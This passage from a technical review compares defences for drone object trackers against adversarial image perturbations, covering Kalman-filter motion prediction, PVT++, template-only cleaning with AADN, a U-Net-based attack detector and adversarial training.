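Part of the delay can be made up by predicting the target's motion. Li, Li and colleagues use a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates an object's position and speed from noisy measurements. It treats the tracker's boxes as the measurements and works in two places:

1. Before the tracker runs, the filter predicts where the target is now and centres the search region there, which makes up for skipped frames.
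2. After the tracker finishes, a second filter moves the box forward to the time at which the drone uses it.

The filters run at about 500 frames per second on a cheap processor, so they add roughly 2 milliseconds per frame, far less than a preprocessor does. For the 15-pixel car, a filter whose speed estimate is off by 20% would place the search region about 4 pixels from the target after one frame at 12 frames per second, instead of 21.

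PVT++ replaces the filters with a small network that learns to predict motion from past boxes and the tracker's features. Li, Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 60% over the trackers without prediction. With SiamRPN++ on its MobileNet backbone, the version that uses only past boxes raised the latency-aware success score on one benchmark from 0.305 to 0.385.

Both studies concern clean video, but an attack on the tracker can also mislead the predictor. The filter estimates the target's speed from the tracker's boxes, so an attack that moves the boxes also corrupts the speed estimate, and the filter carries that error into its next predictions. If an attacker made the box drift steadily left, the predictor would move the next search region further left. PVT++ also uses features that the attack may have distorted. The combination of a preprocessor and prediction therefore needs testing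 on both clean and attacked video.

Prediction also fails when it is most useful. When the drone turns suddenly, the apparent speed of everything in the picture changes, and the filter needs a few frames to catch up. At 12 frames per second, three frames take a quarter of a second. Correcting for the drone's rotation with its motion sensors might help, but neither method uses them.

### Cleaning only the template

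A preprocessor adds the least processing time when it cleans the template once and leaves the search region alone. In tests by Wu, Yu and colleagues, AADN's template network added 0.27 milliseconds per frame. That seems high for a step that runs once per video, so some of it may be variation between runs.

This also does little harm on clean video. The precision of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 fell from 0.905 to 0.884, whereas it fell to 0.850 when AADN cleaned both images. On LaSOT, success rose slightly, from 0.496 to 0.501.

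AADN works well against a perturbation in the template. When CSA altered only the template, AADN raised precision on OTB100 from 0.713 to 0.875, and to 0.856 when the researchers retrained CSA through the defence. But the one-shot attack on the template does far more damage than this form of CSA, and Wu, Yu and colleagues did not test AADN against it.

Cleaning the template is worthwhile because it takes almost no computation, but it does nothing about perturbations in the search region, which most of the published attacks use. A drone that relies on it alone remains vulnerable to Ad2Attack, SPARK and the path-inversion attack.

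### Why the 2024 detector does not save time

The attack detector by Jia, Li and Yuan needs the preprocessor's output, so it cannot be used to switch the preprocessor off between attacks. It works as follows:

1. The reconstruction U-Net rebuilds the incoming frame.
2. A second U-Net of the same design takes the rebuilt frame and produces an attacked version of it, the adversarial reference.
3. The first layer of a ResNet-50 computes features for the original input, the rebuilt frame and the reference.
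4. The program measures how similar the input's features are to those of the rebuilt frame ($s_1$) and to those of the reference ($s_2$).
5. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both above 0.9, it raises an alarm when $s_2 - s_1 \ge 0.04$. Otherwise it raises one when $s_2$ is larger than $s_1$.

Step 5 includes the extra rule because clean frames often closely resemble both images. In the validation videos, 89% of clean frames had both similarities above 0.9, and about a third of these were slightly closer to the reference than to the other image. Without the margin of 0.04, that third would have caused false alarms.

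The detector thus needs two large U-Nets instead of one. Jia, Li and Yuan don't report a running time. They describe the detection as running in parallel with tracking, but the two would have to share one GPU. If the second U-Net took as long as the first, SiamRPN++ would run at about 7 frames per second on the Xavier.

The headline detection rate of 98.9% counts only attacks that reduced the tracker's overlap with the true box by at least 10%. Over all attacked frames, the detector caught between 87.8% and 95.8%, depending on the attack and the benchmark. The false-alarm rate of 4.23% was measured on the untouched frames of videos in which half the frames were attacked, so it appears to apply to single frames.

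The researchers tested the detector only on Ad2Attack and their own variant of it, the same two attacks they used to make the training images. Its performance against CSA, TAP or an attacker who knows about the detector is unknown.

It could still be useful as a warning to the operator. Requiring alarms in, say, five of ten consecutive frames would remove many false alarms, though probably fewer than if errors in each frame were independent, since neighbouring frames look alike and tend to cause the same mistakes.

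A detector that saves time would have to work on the incoming frame alone. Measurements in the same paper suggest this might be possible. In the first layer of ResNet-50, the features of clean frames had a mean of 36.4 and a standard deviation of 38.0, while those of attacked frames had 21.1 and 15.4. SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 backbone already computes such features, so checking them would add almost no computation. But these statistics also change with the scene, and Jia, Li and Yuan chose a reference made from each frame because fixed references did not work on moving backgrounds. An attacker could also add a term to the attack's training loss that keeps the features in the normal range.

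### Training the tracker on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the tracker itself. Each training step computes an attack on a batch of images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights so that the tracker gives the right answer despite the attack. The tracker's size and speed stay the same, so SiamRPN++ would still run at 40 frames per second on the Xavier.

The developer does the extra computation during training. Each step of the attack takes another forward and backward pass through the tracker, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The single-step method that Wu, Yu and colleagues use for AADN only about doubles it. They still prefer a separate network, since retraining a whole tracker takes considerable time and hardware. For a company that builds thousands of drones, a few extra days of training on a desktop computer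 would be worthwhile to keep the full frame rate. A user who bought a drone with a closed tracker cannot retrain it.

The main objection to adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy on clean images. Jia, Ma and colleagues describe a general trade-off between performance and robustness, although they also mention an image classifier with built-in denoising layers whose accuracy on clean images improved slightly. The evidence for trackers is weaker than it looks. The 2025 paper by Jia and colleagues cites two trackers as examples of adversarial training, but one of them used "adversarial learning" to deal with an imbalance in the training data. That technique trains two networks against each other and has little to do with resisting perturbations.

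Preprocessors also lower accuracy on clean video. The U-Net, AADN and CMDN reduce SiamRPN++'s precision by between 2 and 6 points, so this loss would be a decisive objection to adversarial training only if adversarial training reduced precision by clearly more.

The choice of training attack matters as much when retraining the tracker as it does for a preprocessor. In the LRR experiments, retraining SiamRPN++ on CSA alone made it more robust to CSA but less robust to SPARK. Recomputing the attack at every training step, as AADN does, should partly avoid this, because the tracker cannot just learn the patterns of one fixed generator.

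Wu, Yu and Liu (2026), who also worked on AADN and CMDN, present a more recent method in *Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training*. They train the tracker so that its features for an attacked image stay close to those for the clean one, because perturbed and clean features diverge at several scales of the network. They criticise preprocessors for slowing the tracker down and for weak protection against defence-aware attacks. Under such attacks, they report better results than earlier defences, with a limited loss on clean video.

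The abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to say how large the advantage is or whether it holds for drone videos. But the method should add no time per frame, so it is a natural alternative to any preprocessor on a drone. A fair test would run SiamRPN++ once with CMDN and once with adversarial training, on the same Jetson and under the same defence-aware attacks, and score both with the latency-aware evaluation. For AVTrack and other layer-skipping trackers, training should include attacked images that flip the gates.
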